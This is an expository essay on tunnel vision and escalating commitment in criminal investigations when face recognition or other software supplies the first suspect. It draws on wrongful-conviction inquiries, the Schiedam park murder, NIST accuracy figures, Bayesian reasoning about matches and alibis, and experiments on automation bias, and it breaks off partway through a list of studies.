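# Tunnel Vision and Escalating Commitment When an Algorithm Names the First Suspect

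## Tunnel vision, and what it means for an algorithm to name a suspect

Tunnel vision, in criminal justice, is a focus on one suspect or theory so narrow that it distorts how people seek and judge evidence. Official inquiries in Canada, the United States and the Netherlands have identified it as a cause of wrongful convictions. In most of those cases, the first suspicion came from an ordinary source, such as a witness, a tip or a detective's impression of a neighbour. In some cases, police now get their first suspect from software. A program compares a face on security footage with a large collection of photographs, or lists the phones that were near a crime, and detectives start with the person it returns. An algorithmic lead is a name that reaches investigators this way before other evidence points to the same person. Judging whether such a lead produces the same tunnel vision as a tip,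 or a worse kind, first requires understanding what tunnel vision is and how much researchers know about it.

### Where the term comes from

The idea of tunnel vision is older than the term. Macfarlane's *Wrongful Convictions* traces it to 1932, when the Yale law professor Edwin Borchard linked public outrage at horrific crimes to a habit of blaming them on a particular suspect. In 1957 the American judge Jerome Frank, after studying 36 convictions of innocent people, described investigators who "rush to a conclusion, then stubbornly cling to it". Frank thought they were proud of their theory and dismissed whatever did not fit, but he did not think them dishonest.

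The definition of tunnel vision that Canadian courts and prosecutors still quote comes from the case of Guy Paul Morin, whom Ontario police suspected of murdering the nine-year-old girl next door. According to Innocence Canada's *Guy Paul Morin*, the province appealed against his acquittal in 1986, a second trial ended in his conviction in 1992, and the Ontario Court of Appeal acquitted him in January 1995, after DNA tests had ruled him out. The Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin, which reported in 1998 under the former judge Fred Kaufman, defined tunnel vision as a "single-minded and overly narrow focus on a particular investigative or prosecutorial theory" that unreasonably colours how a person evaluates information and acts on it. "Unreasonably" matters because every investigation has to narrow at some point, and a detective who follows the strongest lead has not yet made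 a mistake. Kaufman believed that no officer or prosecutor "ever intended to convict an innocent person", according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Morin Inquiry Report*. The Commission put some of the blame on giving officers standing for holding the "best" suspect, which leads teams to compete and cut themselves off from one another.

Legal scholars then shifted the emphasis from narrow focus to the handling of evidence. Martin (2004), in *Lessons about Justice from the "Laboratory" of Wrongful Convictions*, which condenses a 2002 law review article, defines tunnel vision as preconceptions and mental shortcuts that lead police to select evidence against their chosen suspect and to ignore or suppress evidence that points away from guilt. Martin says the trigger is pressure to close the case, caused by publicity or a shortage of resources. Findley and Scott (2006), in *The Multiple Dimensions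 of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases*, kept much of Martin's wording and applied the idea to prosecutors, judges and even defence lawyers. They trace tunnel vision to ordinary human thinking, the pressures of an adversarial system, and rules that require it. One of their examples, which the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Tunnel Vision* repeats, is the Reid technique of interrogation, in which officers assume they can break the suspect down and obtain a confession.

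A definition that broad covers almost any error in a failed investigation. In *Case Deconstruction of Criminal Investigative Failures*, Rossmo and Pollock (2018) complain that "tunnel vision" is used as a vague umbrella term, which makes it hard to study. They say confirmation bias is easier to identify because psychologists have defined it in measurable terms. Their complaint is fair, and it matters more when the lead comes from a machine, because only one of the biases the term covers involves machines.

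### What is under the umbrella

Tunnel vision in the strict sense concerns whom and what investigators look at. In Noxubee County, Mississippi, in the early 1990s, police faced two very similar killings of three-year-old girls, and each time they settled on the mother's current or former boyfriend. Both men went to prison. Meterko (2021) recounts in *What Is Cognitive Bias and How Does It Contribute to Wrongful Conviction* that DNA evidence later identified the killer in both cases as another man, who had been a person of interest in the original investigations.

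Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Understanding Tunnel Vision* distinguishes tunnel vision, which narrows an investigation to a single target, from confirmation bias, which filters the evidence about that target. Less than 24 hours after Catherine Carroll's body was found in Newfoundland, the main investigator decided that her son Gregory Parsons had killed her. Police then regarded Parsons's demeanour as suspicious, but Antonio Lamer, the retired chief justice who reviewed the case, thought it meaningless.

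Belief perseverance means holding on to a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. In 2001, police in Brooklyn thought a murder victim had died of stab wounds, and Bladimil Arroyo confessed under interrogation to stabbing him. The medical examiner then found that the man had been shot dead. Prosecutors kept Arroyo as their suspect and told the jury that he had claimed a stabbing to play down his part. The jury convicted him, and the conviction stood until 2019. Meterko classes this as confirmation bias, and Macfarlane treats belief perseverance as a subset of it, but the narrower term is useful here. A detective who still suspected a man after an analyst had withdrawn the face match would be doing much what those prosecutors did.

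Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of one's own earlier decisions or investments. For example, a police chief might announce an arrest on television, receive a laboratory result that does not fit, and then assign four more detectives to the same suspect. An officer from another city who read the same file that day might also believe the suspect is guilty, but would have no announcement to defend.

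Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contradictory information too little. For example, a driver might follow satellite navigation past a "road closed" sign. The driver trusts the navigation too much, but has no theory about the road and has invested nothing in it.

These can be very hard to tell apart in a police file. Suppose a detective has a face recognition match and disregards exculpatory evidence (evidence that points towards innocence), in this case a time sheet that puts the suspect at work. She may trust the software more than the time sheet, she may be reading the time sheet in light of a belief that any tip would have given her, or she may be protecting an arrest she has already made. All three produce the same entry in the file but call for different remedies. Handing the case to a colleague addresses her wish to protect the arrest, but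 it does little about misplaced trust in the software if the colleague also sees the match.

### What reviews of failed investigations found

Rossmo and Pollock, of Texas State University, began with 275 investigative failures. They scored each from 0 to 5 on how much information was available and on how far people agreed that the investigation had failed, then kept the 50 with the highest scores. Forty-three were wrongful convictions and three were wrongful arrests. In the other four, police had neglected the crime, failed to solve it when they should have, or failed to make an arrest. Two researchers, at least one of them an experienced investigator of major crimes, reviewed each case using trial transcripts, inquiry reports, interviews and press coverage.

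Rossmo and Pollock listed 363 causes, about seven per case. Confirmation bias was the most common with 37 entries and tunnel vision was second with 24; "rush to judgment" had 19. Among the causes they marked as leading directly to the failure, confirmation bias appeared 22 times and tunnel vision only five. That fits a sequence they describe as common, in which detectives narrow their focus early and their later misreading of evidence leads directly to the failure. A horrible murder brings publicity and pressure. Detectives judge too soon, shift from examining the evidence to building a case around a suspect, and then collect or assess evidence badly. Investigators failed to assess the reliability of evidence in 92 per cent of the cases and failed to collect evidence in 58 per cent. In a law review article from the same project, *Confirmation Bias and Other Systemic Causes of Wrongful Convictions*,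 Rossmo and Pollock (2019) gave the central role to confirmation bias and other thinking errors.

These counts are less certain than they look. Twenty of the cases carry both labels, and the coders had to decide how to separate the two with a term they call vague in their own report. They also knew how each case had ended, as do most official reviewers. Allen Farrah, a retired officer of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, examined the murder investigation in Saint John, New Brunswick, that sent Robert Mailman and Walter Gillespie to prison for 18 and 21 years. He attributed its failure largely to tunnel vision, according to Country 94's *Tunnel vision led to wrongful convictions in Saint John murder* (2025). He may well be right, since the detectives had relied heavily on a witness whose statements were inconsistent. But he read the file after a court had found both men not guilty, and knowing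 that makes early decisions look worse.

A larger difficulty is that all 50 cases were already known failures when they were selected. Rossmo and Pollock acknowledge that "we rarely study non-failures", so nobody knows how often the same facts end well. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 murder investigations end in conviction, that 20 of them convict the wrong person, and that detectives had fixed on a suspect early in 15 of those 20. If detectives had also done so in 300 of the 980 sound cases, early fixation would be very dangerous, because 4.8 per cent of cases with it (15 of 315) would end in a wrongful conviction, against 0.7 per cent of cases without it (5 of 685). If they had done so in 735 of the 980, the rate would be 2 per cent both with early fixation (15 of 750) and without it (5 of 250), so fixation would make no difference. A study of only the 20 wrongful convictions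 would find early fixation in 15 of them in both scenarios.

Forty-five of the 50 crimes in Rossmo and Pollock's sample were murders, which put investigators under pressure, whereas many of the known wrongful arrests after a face recognition match concern theft, shoplifting or robbery. Martin suspects that less notorious or less serious cases may be even more open to shortcuts and bias, but this sample cannot settle whether they are.

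### The Schiedam park murder

A single well-documented case can show the order in which things happened. On 22 June 2000, a man attacked two children in the Beatrixpark in Schiedam, near Rotterdam. A ten-year-old girl died. An eleven-year-old boy survived by pretending to be dead and gave the police a detailed description of the attacker.

Police had reason to suspect Kees B, a 31-year-old man. According to ProDemos' *Rechtenteller Casuskaarten* (2016), Dutch teaching material about the courts, he had no firm alibi, someone had seen his bicycle at the scene, the knife resembled one he used at work, and he had certainly been near the spot soon after the crime, because he had called the police. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) adds that he had a history of paedophilic behaviour and had approached another boy in the same park. Police soon concentrated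 on him. He confessed under questioning and withdrew the confession a day later.

The rest of the evidence fitted Kees B badly. He did not match the boy's description, and the boy himself came under suspicion. Cleiren's *Vijftien jaar na de evaluatie van de Schiedammer parkmoord* reports that forensic scientists found none of Kees B's DNA but did find two traces that pointed to an unknown third person. Lenz and colleagues write that tachograph data from his work showed he could not have reached the park in time. In their slightly more ambiguous version of the case, written for an experiment with German police officers, the crime takes place between 17:15 and 17:34, and the suspect clocks out of a workplace 11 minutes away too late to arrive before 17:27. That leaves him at most seven minutes to find two children, lead them into the bushes, attack them and get away.

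The judges knew about the possible third person. Cleiren notes that the point came up explicitly at the trial and again on appeal, though people later argued over how fully the laboratory had reported its findings on the lace used as the murder weapon. On 29 May 2001 the Rotterdam court sentenced Kees B to 18 years and compulsory psychiatric treatment for this crime and earlier sexual offences. According to ProDemos' *Rechtenteller Informatiekaarten* (2016), the judges found no single piece of evidence convincing enough but thought the combination irrefutable.

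The bicycle, the presence near the scene and the call to the police all follow from one fact, that he was in the park. An innocent passer-by who came upon the crime would have produced the same evidence. Independent corroboration would have tied him to the attack without relying on whatever first made him a suspect. The confession seemed to do this, but it came from an interrogation that took place because he was already the suspect.

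The appeal court upheld Kees B's conviction in March 2002, and the Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2003. In August 2004 another man, Wik H, told investigators about his part in the crime. On 7 September the Supreme Court still turned down a request to reopen the case. According to a parliamentary paper of the Tweede Kamer (2005), the Dutch lower house, prosecutors released Kees B that December, before any final ruling, because they had become convinced that he was not guilty. A court convicted Wik H in April 2005. The official review by the prosecutor Frits Posthumus (2005), which led to reforms in Dutch policing, criticised the lack of internal challenge, the failure to investigate alternative scenarios, and tunnel vision.

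### How software comes to name a person

Kees B entered the file because he had been in the park. A face recognition search can bring in someone with no known connection to the place, the victim or the day. The usual search runs like this:

1. Investigators obtain a picture of the unknown offender, often a still from a security camera or a phone. This is the probe image. They may crop it, brighten it or choose among several frames.
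2. The software locates the face and converts it into a long list of numbers, called a template. Engineers train the system so that two photographs of the same person tend to give similar lists and photographs of different people tend to give dissimilar ones.
3. The software compares this template with those of the photographs in a database and computes a similarity score for each. The database may hold custody photographs, driving licence pictures or, in the case of the company Clearview AI, billions of images gathered from the web.
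4. The software ranks the scores and returns the most similar faces, which make up the candidate list. Some agencies ask for a fixed number of candidates, others for every face above a chosen score.
5. A person looks through the list and picks one candidate or none. If an analyst does this, the detective may receive only a single name, often with a warning that it is a lead and no ground for arrest.

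A database search ranks the people on file by how closely they resemble the probe image, whereas software that unlocks a phone compares one face with one stored owner. An agency that asks for 20 candidates gets 20, even if the offender has never been in the database. Strictly, the software does not name anybody. The "match" reported to a detective combines the software's ranking with someone's judgement by eye, and the detective may know little about how either was reached. Detectives are then supposed to look for corroboration, for instance by showing a witness the candidate's photograph in a lineup with photographs of fillers, people they know to be innocent.

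Other software leads police to names in different ways. In a location-data search, police ask a company which devices were inside a given area during a given period, then ask who owns the ones that interest them. The result places a phone near a crime, usually along with many phones of people who were only passing. Number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles, turn each plate into text and check it against a list of wanted vehicles, or store it for later searches. They can misread a character, and even a correct reading identifies only the vehicle, not the driver. Accounting software may show a shortfall, which casts suspicion on whoever was responsible for the account. Between 1999 and 2015 the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches, relying on losses that appeared in its faulty Horizon system. In those cases the output indicated both that a crime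 had happened and who had committed it. Macfarlane had given a similar warning without discussing computers, that investigators can also fix too early on the belief that a crime has taken place at all.

These leads can all come very early. Rossmo (2021) holds in *Dissecting a Criminal Investigation* that detectives should ideally gather the available evidence and work out what it implies before they move on to suspects, and he blames a premature shift to suspects for a number of wrongful convictions. He concedes that tips often pour in long before that work is done, so software did not create the problem. But a search of a photograph database can take minutes, so a detective may have a name and a face before anyone has interviewed the witnesses.

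### One question in two parts

The Schiedam case shows that police can fixate on a suspect without software. A wrongful arrest after a face match is therefore weak evidence that the software made the police more stubborn, because they might have clung just as hard to a name from an anonymous caller.

Researchers can test whether any early lead causes fixation by giving investigators the same file with and without an early suspect and seeing how they treat the evidence that arrives afterwards. To test whether a machine's lead causes more fixation than a human one, they need to keep the file and the suspect the same and change only the source, so that some investigators believe the name came from software and others believe it came from a witness or a tip.

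The sources must also be equally good for the comparison to be fair. The likelihood ratio measures how good a source's evidence is. It is the probability of the evidence if the suspect is guilty, divided by its probability if the suspect is innocent. If a certain kind of match is 100 times as probable for a guilty suspect as for an innocent one, and a certain kind of tip only five times, a detective is right to give the match more weight. The machine has extra authority only if people give its lead too much weight for its likelihood ratio, and by a wider margin than they do with a tip, or if the same solid alibi moves them less than it should because the name came from a computer.

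The two answers can differ. If early leads cause fixation regardless of their source, rules written for face recognition alone would miss most of the problem. Even then, software could add to the number of wrongful arrests by giving police an early name in cases where they would otherwise have had none.

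## How much a match proves and how later evidence should change it

A detective can be right to set aside an alibi, such as a time sheet that puts the suspect at work, if a laboratory has already found his DNA under the victim's fingernails. Whether she is right depends on how strong the case was before the alibi turned up. When that case consists of a face match, judging its strength requires knowing how often such matches are right. Nobody has measured this for police work as a whole, but researchers know a good deal about what causes wrong matches.

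### Why a search returns a lookalike

If the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, all of them are wrong when the offender is not in the database. Patrick Grother tests these programs at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public benchmarks, and in *Face Recognition* (2026) he therefore puts the false alarm rate for such searches at 100 per cent.

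An agency can instead set a threshold, a similarity score below which the software returns nothing. NIST (2019) calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification". A threshold protects people only if the operator doesn't lower it. In Grother's illustration of how Clearview AI's product works, a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and the operator may then lower the threshold to 42 and get two leads.

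The detective usually cannot tell whether the offender was in the gallery of photos the algorithm searched. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no standard way to determine this, in research or in practice, and that some systems may return the top candidate without any check.

In a large database, the wrong person can look very much like the offender. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, took eight men from a collection of police booking photographs, left each man's own pictures out of the search, and recorded how similar the best remaining match was. On a scale where identical templates score 1, the average rose from 0.18 with 500 images to 0.25 with 5,000 and 0.41 with about 24,000. The sample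 is small, and the difference between the two smaller databases could be chance. But the best match should get closer as the number of candidates grows, and earlier studies of database size support this. Police databases are also far larger. The search that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Michigan covered 49 million photographs.

How much a match proves depends most on how many people on file belong to the same demographic group as the offender. Argueta and colleagues note that doubling the number of men in a database makes searches for men less accurate and hardly affects searches for women. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) likewise found that false matches were about ten times rarer between people from different demographic groups than between people from the same group. A group that police arrest more often will therefore have more potential lookalikes on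 file for its own members.

A bigger database is more likely to include the offender, so the share of searches that end with the right name may rise as the database grows. But the remaining wrong names become more convincing, and people have trouble catching these errors. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment in which professional examiners compared a probe image with the eight most similar passport photographs and found the right person only about 70 per cent of the time. In another experiment, better software made the examiner's task harder because the wrong faces on its lists were closer lookalikes. A witness who later sees the lookalike in a lineup faces the same difficulty.

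### What a poor picture does

In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) degraded the probe images in searches where the right person was always on file. The right person's score fell, sometimes below someone else's, while other people's scores barely changed. When the researchers shrank the images from 224 by 224 pixels to 28 by 28, the wrong person ranked first in more than 10 per cent of searches for women.

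Pangelinan and colleagues tested images as small as 14 by 14 pixels, with about five pixels between the eyes, and included searches for people who were not on file. With a threshold chosen on clear photographs, the system accepted fewer than 2 per cent of the people who were on file. That threshold is safe but nearly useless, so an operator has an obvious motive to lower it. With the best possible threshold for images that poor, the system accepted between 28 and 38 per cent of the people who were not on file. When it accepted someone who was on file, it gave the right name only 66 to 84 per cent of the time. If half of the people police search for are on file, an accepted name would be right roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the time at those rates.

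A match from a poor picture can still be useful evidence. The same team ran ten separately trained copies of one program and accepted a name only when all ten ranked the same person first. Even at 14 by 14 pixels, this method accepted a name for fewer than 3 per cent of the people who were not on file. When it accepted a name for someone who was on file, the name was right at least 97 per cent of the time. But it rejected more than half of the people on file.

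In these tests picture quality mattered far more than database size. But the largest database held only about 13,000 people, all of them Black men, and the researchers had blurred or shrunk good booking photographs by computer. Real footage also has hats, odd angles and bad light. We don't yet know whether quality still matters more than size among millions of faces. Grother also warns of a different problem with very small faces: the software can give a high score to images of two different people, so a high score on a tiny face is weaker evidence than it seems.

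### What NIST's figures measure

NIST reports two error rates for searches, and *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) explains how testers calculate them. For the false positive identification rate, they search for people they know are absent from the database and count how often the software returns anybody above the threshold. For the false negative identification rate, they search for people they know are present and count how often the right person fails to appear above the threshold. Neither rate is the probability that a given match is wrong, because that also depends on how often police search for people who are not on file.

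The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that, as of early 2025, the leading program for searching 1.6 million mugshots with another mugshot had a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent and missed 0.05 per cent of the people who were in the database. In March 2026, the best program for comparing two mugshots missed about one in 500 pairs showing the same person, at a setting that wrongly accepted one in a million pairs showing different people. Vendors still compete over small improvements, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most scenarios of NIST's latest search benchmark.

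If half of the people searched for are on file, a name above the threshold would be right more than 99 per cent of the time at the early-2025 error rates.

That figure holds for mugshots, in which the face fills the frame and points straight at the camera. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) cites NIST's warning that accuracy declines without a dedicated photographic environment and quality checks. The paper suggests that one factor in the documented wrongful arrests was misplaced confidence that surveillance stills would give mugshot-quality results. Accuracy drops even with images much better than a typical still. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the program that performed best on mugshots missed one person in 500 with those images, but about one in 30 when it searched a database of visa photographs for a face from a kiosk camera.

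An average can also hide large differences between groups. In NIST's one-to-one tests, the leading program of March 2025 wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 among West African women over 65. The Federation cautions that small groups give noisy estimates, and one vendor's chief scientist told it that the gap between racial groups in practice is closer to 1.5 times. NIST ran these tests on pictures like those used at passport checks, so the results don't show how large the gap is on surveillance footage.

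The software can still succeed on difficult pictures. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people, and current programs ranked it first with a high score when the probe was a full profile or a face in shadow. In a NIST video test, Hom and colleagues compared the best programs of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. In an airport concourse, with a database of 48,000, the miss rate fell from 35 to 5 per cent. On television footage of public figures, with only 935 people on file, it fell from 62 to 20 per cent. The gains were large, but the databases were small by police standards. The vendor ROC (2024) has urged NIST to add this video test to its continuing benchmarks, which implies that the regular rankings did not yet include it.

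Police add steps that no benchmark covers. In the Center on Privacy & Technology's *A Forensic Without the Science*, Clare Garvie concludes that face recognition, as American police use it, is probably unreliable evidence of identity, and that the software and the person checking its results may compound each other's mistakes. In a 2023 article for the magazine of the NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, Garvie reports that officers have edited the images they search with, pasting another person's eyes over closed ones and replacing an open mouth and chin with the lower half of a face from the internet. New York police have also searched with a photograph of a celebrity who resembled the suspect. Garvie knew of no study that had tested the whole process, including both the software and human judgement.

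That supports "of unknown reliability" better than "unreliable". The known errors don't give us an error rate either. The Federation counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, and New York police alone made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in their first five years of using it, but these numbers come from different places and periods, and nobody knows how many mistakes have stayed hidden. Garvie is still right that without some idea of how reliable a lead is, an officer cannot know how much further investigation is enough.

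### How the odds should move

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how new evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 points towards guilt and a ratio below 1 points away from it. In an example with invented numbers, police have a still of a robber's face. There is a 50 per cent chance that he is in the database and, if he is, an 80 per cent chance that the software ranks him first. The top name is therefore right in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of searches. In another 50 per cent the robber is not on file, and in the last 10 per cent he is on file but someone else ranks above him. The odds that the top name is right are 40 to 60, or about 0.67.

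The detective then obtains a time-clock record that places the suspect at work across town. Suppose such a record would exist for half of all innocent suspects, because half of them were at work, and for 2 per cent of guilty ones, because a colleague clocked in for them. Its likelihood ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04. Multiplying 0.67 by 0.04 gives odds of guilt of about 0.027, a probability of just under 3 per cent, so she should now think the man is almost certainly innocent.

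Nobody knows how likely an offender is to be on file. If the chance were 20 per cent, the top name would be right 16 per cent of the time, and the record would cut that to under 1 per cent. If it were 90 per cent, the top name would be right 72 per cent of the time, and the record would cut that to about 9 per cent. On any of these assumptions, the record comes close to clearing the suspect.

The match narrows the field a great deal but still leaves much doubt, because any given person was very unlikely to be the robber before the search. Say the database holds a million people, each of whom has one chance in two million of being the robber before the search. A given person has an 80 per cent chance of ranking first if he is the robber, and about a 0.6 in a million chance if he is not, so the match has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 million. That is very strong evidence, but it raises the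 probability that he is the robber from one in two million to only 40 per cent. A detective who heard only the likelihood ratio might well think the case was solved.

### Three routes to the same mistake

The same example shows how a detective can end up too suspicious after an alibi has come to light, or could have.

| What the detective does | Belief before the record | Ratio she gives the record | Belief after |
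|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both correctly | 40% | 0.04 | 3% |
| Overrates the match | 99% | 0.04 | 80% |
| Discounts the record | 40% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Never seeks the record | 40% | none | 40% |

Discounting contrary evidence is the most familiar of these. The detective judges the strength of the match roughly correctly, but she decides that workers constantly cheat time clocks, so she treats the time-clock record as half as probable for a guilty man as for an innocent one. She therefore halves the odds of guilt when she should have divided them by 25.

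If she never looks for the record, 40 per cent is a fair estimate given what she knows. Her mistake is not looking, and she makes it worse if she treats the record's absence from the file as a sign of guilt. Her suspicion should rise to about 57 per cent only if she checks and finds no record, because half of innocent suspects would have had one.

Overrating the match is harder to see from outside. The detective can reach 99 per cent simply by applying NIST's mugshot results to a blurred still. Her odds are then 99 to 1, and the record correctly divides them by 25, leaving about 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. She now thinks it four times as likely that somebody clocked in for the suspect as that he is innocent. That follows from her starting odds, but a colleague reading the file would think she was explaining away the alibi. Training her to take alibis more seriously would not fix the problem,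 which is that nobody told her how often a match from such a picture is wrong. A second, independent record of the same strength would still leave her at 14 per cent, when the right answer by then is about 0.1 per cent.

We can tell whether a detective overrated the match or discounted the alibi record only if we know how sure she was before and after she saw the record. Police files rarely contain either figure, but experimenters can ask for both, including in experiments that test whether people trust software more than a human source. The two errors can also occur together. A detective who starts out 99 per cent sure and gives the record a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ends up 98 per cent sure, even though the alibi should nearly have cleared the man.

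## Whether investigators trust a machine's lead more than a person's

A detective who starts out 99 per cent sure of a face match will go on suspecting a man whose alibi should almost have cleared him. A common explanation for such overconfidence is that people trust leads from computers. This could mean that software sways people's judgement, that it sways them more than a person with the same opinion would, or that people are slower to accept an alibi when software supplied the name. There is good evidence that software sways people, and reasonable evidence that a human verdict sways them about as much. No published experiment seems to have directly tested the third possibility.

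### Reasons to expect more trust, and less

People who pass on information hesitate, stumble and rephrase, and listeners use these signs to judge how sure the speaker is, but software gives no such signs. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may therefore read confidence into its output. It also describes a mistaken belief that using technology removes bias. Numbers may add to the effect because they look more exact than a witness saying "I think that's him". A detective who sees "98" beside a face could easily take it for a 98 per cent chance that this is the right man, although a similarity score is not a probability.

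The idea of automation bias comes largely from studies of aircraft cockpits and hospitals. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, report that this research explains the bias in part by people's belief that automated systems are inherently superior, and in part by their wish to avoid the effort of searching for and weighing information themselves. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) use the term "algorithm appreciation" for the tendency to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm.

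Other experiments found the opposite. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, for example of how well business school applicants would do. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake, a pattern called algorithm aversion.

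But those people found out quickly and clearly that the model had been wrong, and detectives often don't. If a match points to the wrong man and the detective drops him, she may never learn whether he was innocent or she just couldn't prove the case. If he pleads guilty for a lighter sentence, the case counts as a success. If a court clears him years later, she may have moved to another unit. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, point out that experience improves accuracy only when people find out whether their decisions were right. Training could make up for some of this, but they cite a report that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

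Missing feedback may prevent aversion to an algorithm and also lead detectives to trust it too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A detective who never hears about the wrong matches would think her aid was always right. This argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often detectives learn that a match was wrong.

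### How far the output sways people

Human reviewers would miss some wrong matches even if they had no opinion about software. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed each of 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of good, passport-style photographs and asked whether the two faces belonged to the same person. Nine of the pairs showed different people whose faces one of four commercial programs had scored as very similar. The researchers didn't tell the volunteers what the program had decided.

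The volunteers missed more of the program's false matches when its threshold was strict. At a lenient setting, where the software wrongly accepts between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, they accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches. At a strict setting, where it wrongly accepts between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21 per cent. A strict threshold lets fewer errors through, but those that remain pair people who look more alike. At the strict setting, the volunteers also found some programs' errors harder to spot than others', although the programs were about equally accurate.

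Real searches are probably harder, since these photographs were clear and the researchers could draw lookalikes from only about 2,000 people. But most of the pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers more likely to answer "different". They missed a third of the true matches.

The software picked the wrong man because he looks like the offender, so a detective who sees a strong resemblance between his photograph and the still is not necessarily deferring to the machine. To measure the effect of trust, researchers have to keep the faces the same and change what people believe about them.

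Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to judge whether pairs of faces showed the same person, and excluded 33 who failed a check with celebrity faces. The rest rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. One group saw only the faces. Two other groups also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer for one group and to a human for the other. For each pair, half of the volunteers in each of these two groups saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels carried no information.

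When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly called them the same 25 per cent of the time if the label read "same person", 17 per cent if it read "different people" and 19 per cent if there was no label. Howard and colleagues then used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. They found that the labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before saying "same", with no reliable change in how well they could tell faces apart. A detective who knows about a match may therefore study the two pictures as carefully as she otherwise would and still accept a weaker likeness.

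Stewart and Kukucka tested confidence scores instead of labels. They asked 149 American adults, recruited online, to act as face examiners. Each participant saw a surveillance image from a real investigation next to three candidates, all presumably innocent, whom a face recognition program had supposedly returned. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants then rated each candidate's similarity to the offender on a seven-point scale. Their ratings averaged 4.21 for the candidate with the 98, 3.58 for the one with the 90 and 3.20 for the one with the 84.

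The scores had no visible effect on whom participants picked. Of the 110 who identified somebody, 34.5 per cent chose the candidate with the highest score, 31.8 per cent the one with the middle score and 33.6 per cent the one with the lowest. This is possibly because 84 also sounds high, so participants may have thought the software was recommending all three. Nobody was shown a candidate with a low score, such as 40, or one whom the software had not returned.

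Another possible reason is that many participants weren't paying attention. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude anyone who made more than one mistake on six simple statements about what they had seen. Only 21 of the 149 would have passed, so they kept everyone. Inattention tends to weaken an effect, so this experiment is poor evidence that scores don't affect choices. The participants were also lay people, and the candidates did not look much like the offender, whereas a search of a large database would return closer lookalikes.

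The same participants did a second task, in which each candidate came with a random biographical detail instead of a score. Of the 84 who picked somebody, 51 per cent chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, and 23 per cent chose the one who had served in the Coast Guard. A criminal record therefore affected choices, although a score had not. But the candidates were all Black in this task and all White in the first, and most participants were White, so the candidates' race may explain the difference as well as the type of information does.

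A machine's ranking can sway specialists too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which Dror and colleagues (2012) ran searches in a police fingerprint database and shuffled the order of the candidates before giving the lists to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

### Whether a person's verdict sways them as much

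Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, the human equivalent of a good face recognition program. Some police forces employ them to identify people on CCTV. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) used a fictional one in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*. They showed 195 people 36 clips, each about five seconds long, of a man walking down a corridor. After each clip, participants read that a super-recogniser had said the next photograph matched the man, had said it did not, or had not seen it. They then saw the photograph and decided for themselves whether it matched.

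When the photograph showed somebody else, participants wrongly accepted it about 25 per cent of the time after a false "match", 21 per cent with no verdict and 17 per cent after a correct "no match". Howard and colleagues found a very similar pattern, although this task was harder because it relied on memory. The difference between a false "match" and no verdict could be due to chance. A false "no match" had a clearer effect, raising the error rate from about 18 to about 25 per cent when the photograph showed the right man. A good memory for faces gave no visible protection, but only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser, so the study provides little evidence about that group.

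This shows that a trusted person can bias people about faces. It can't show whether a computer would have done so more strongly, because Curley and colleagues did not include one. Besides Howard's labels, three sets of experiments compared the two directly:

- Pearson and colleagues asked 295 people to decide whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Every face came with guidance, supposedly from AI for some participants and from humans for the others, which was right half of the time.
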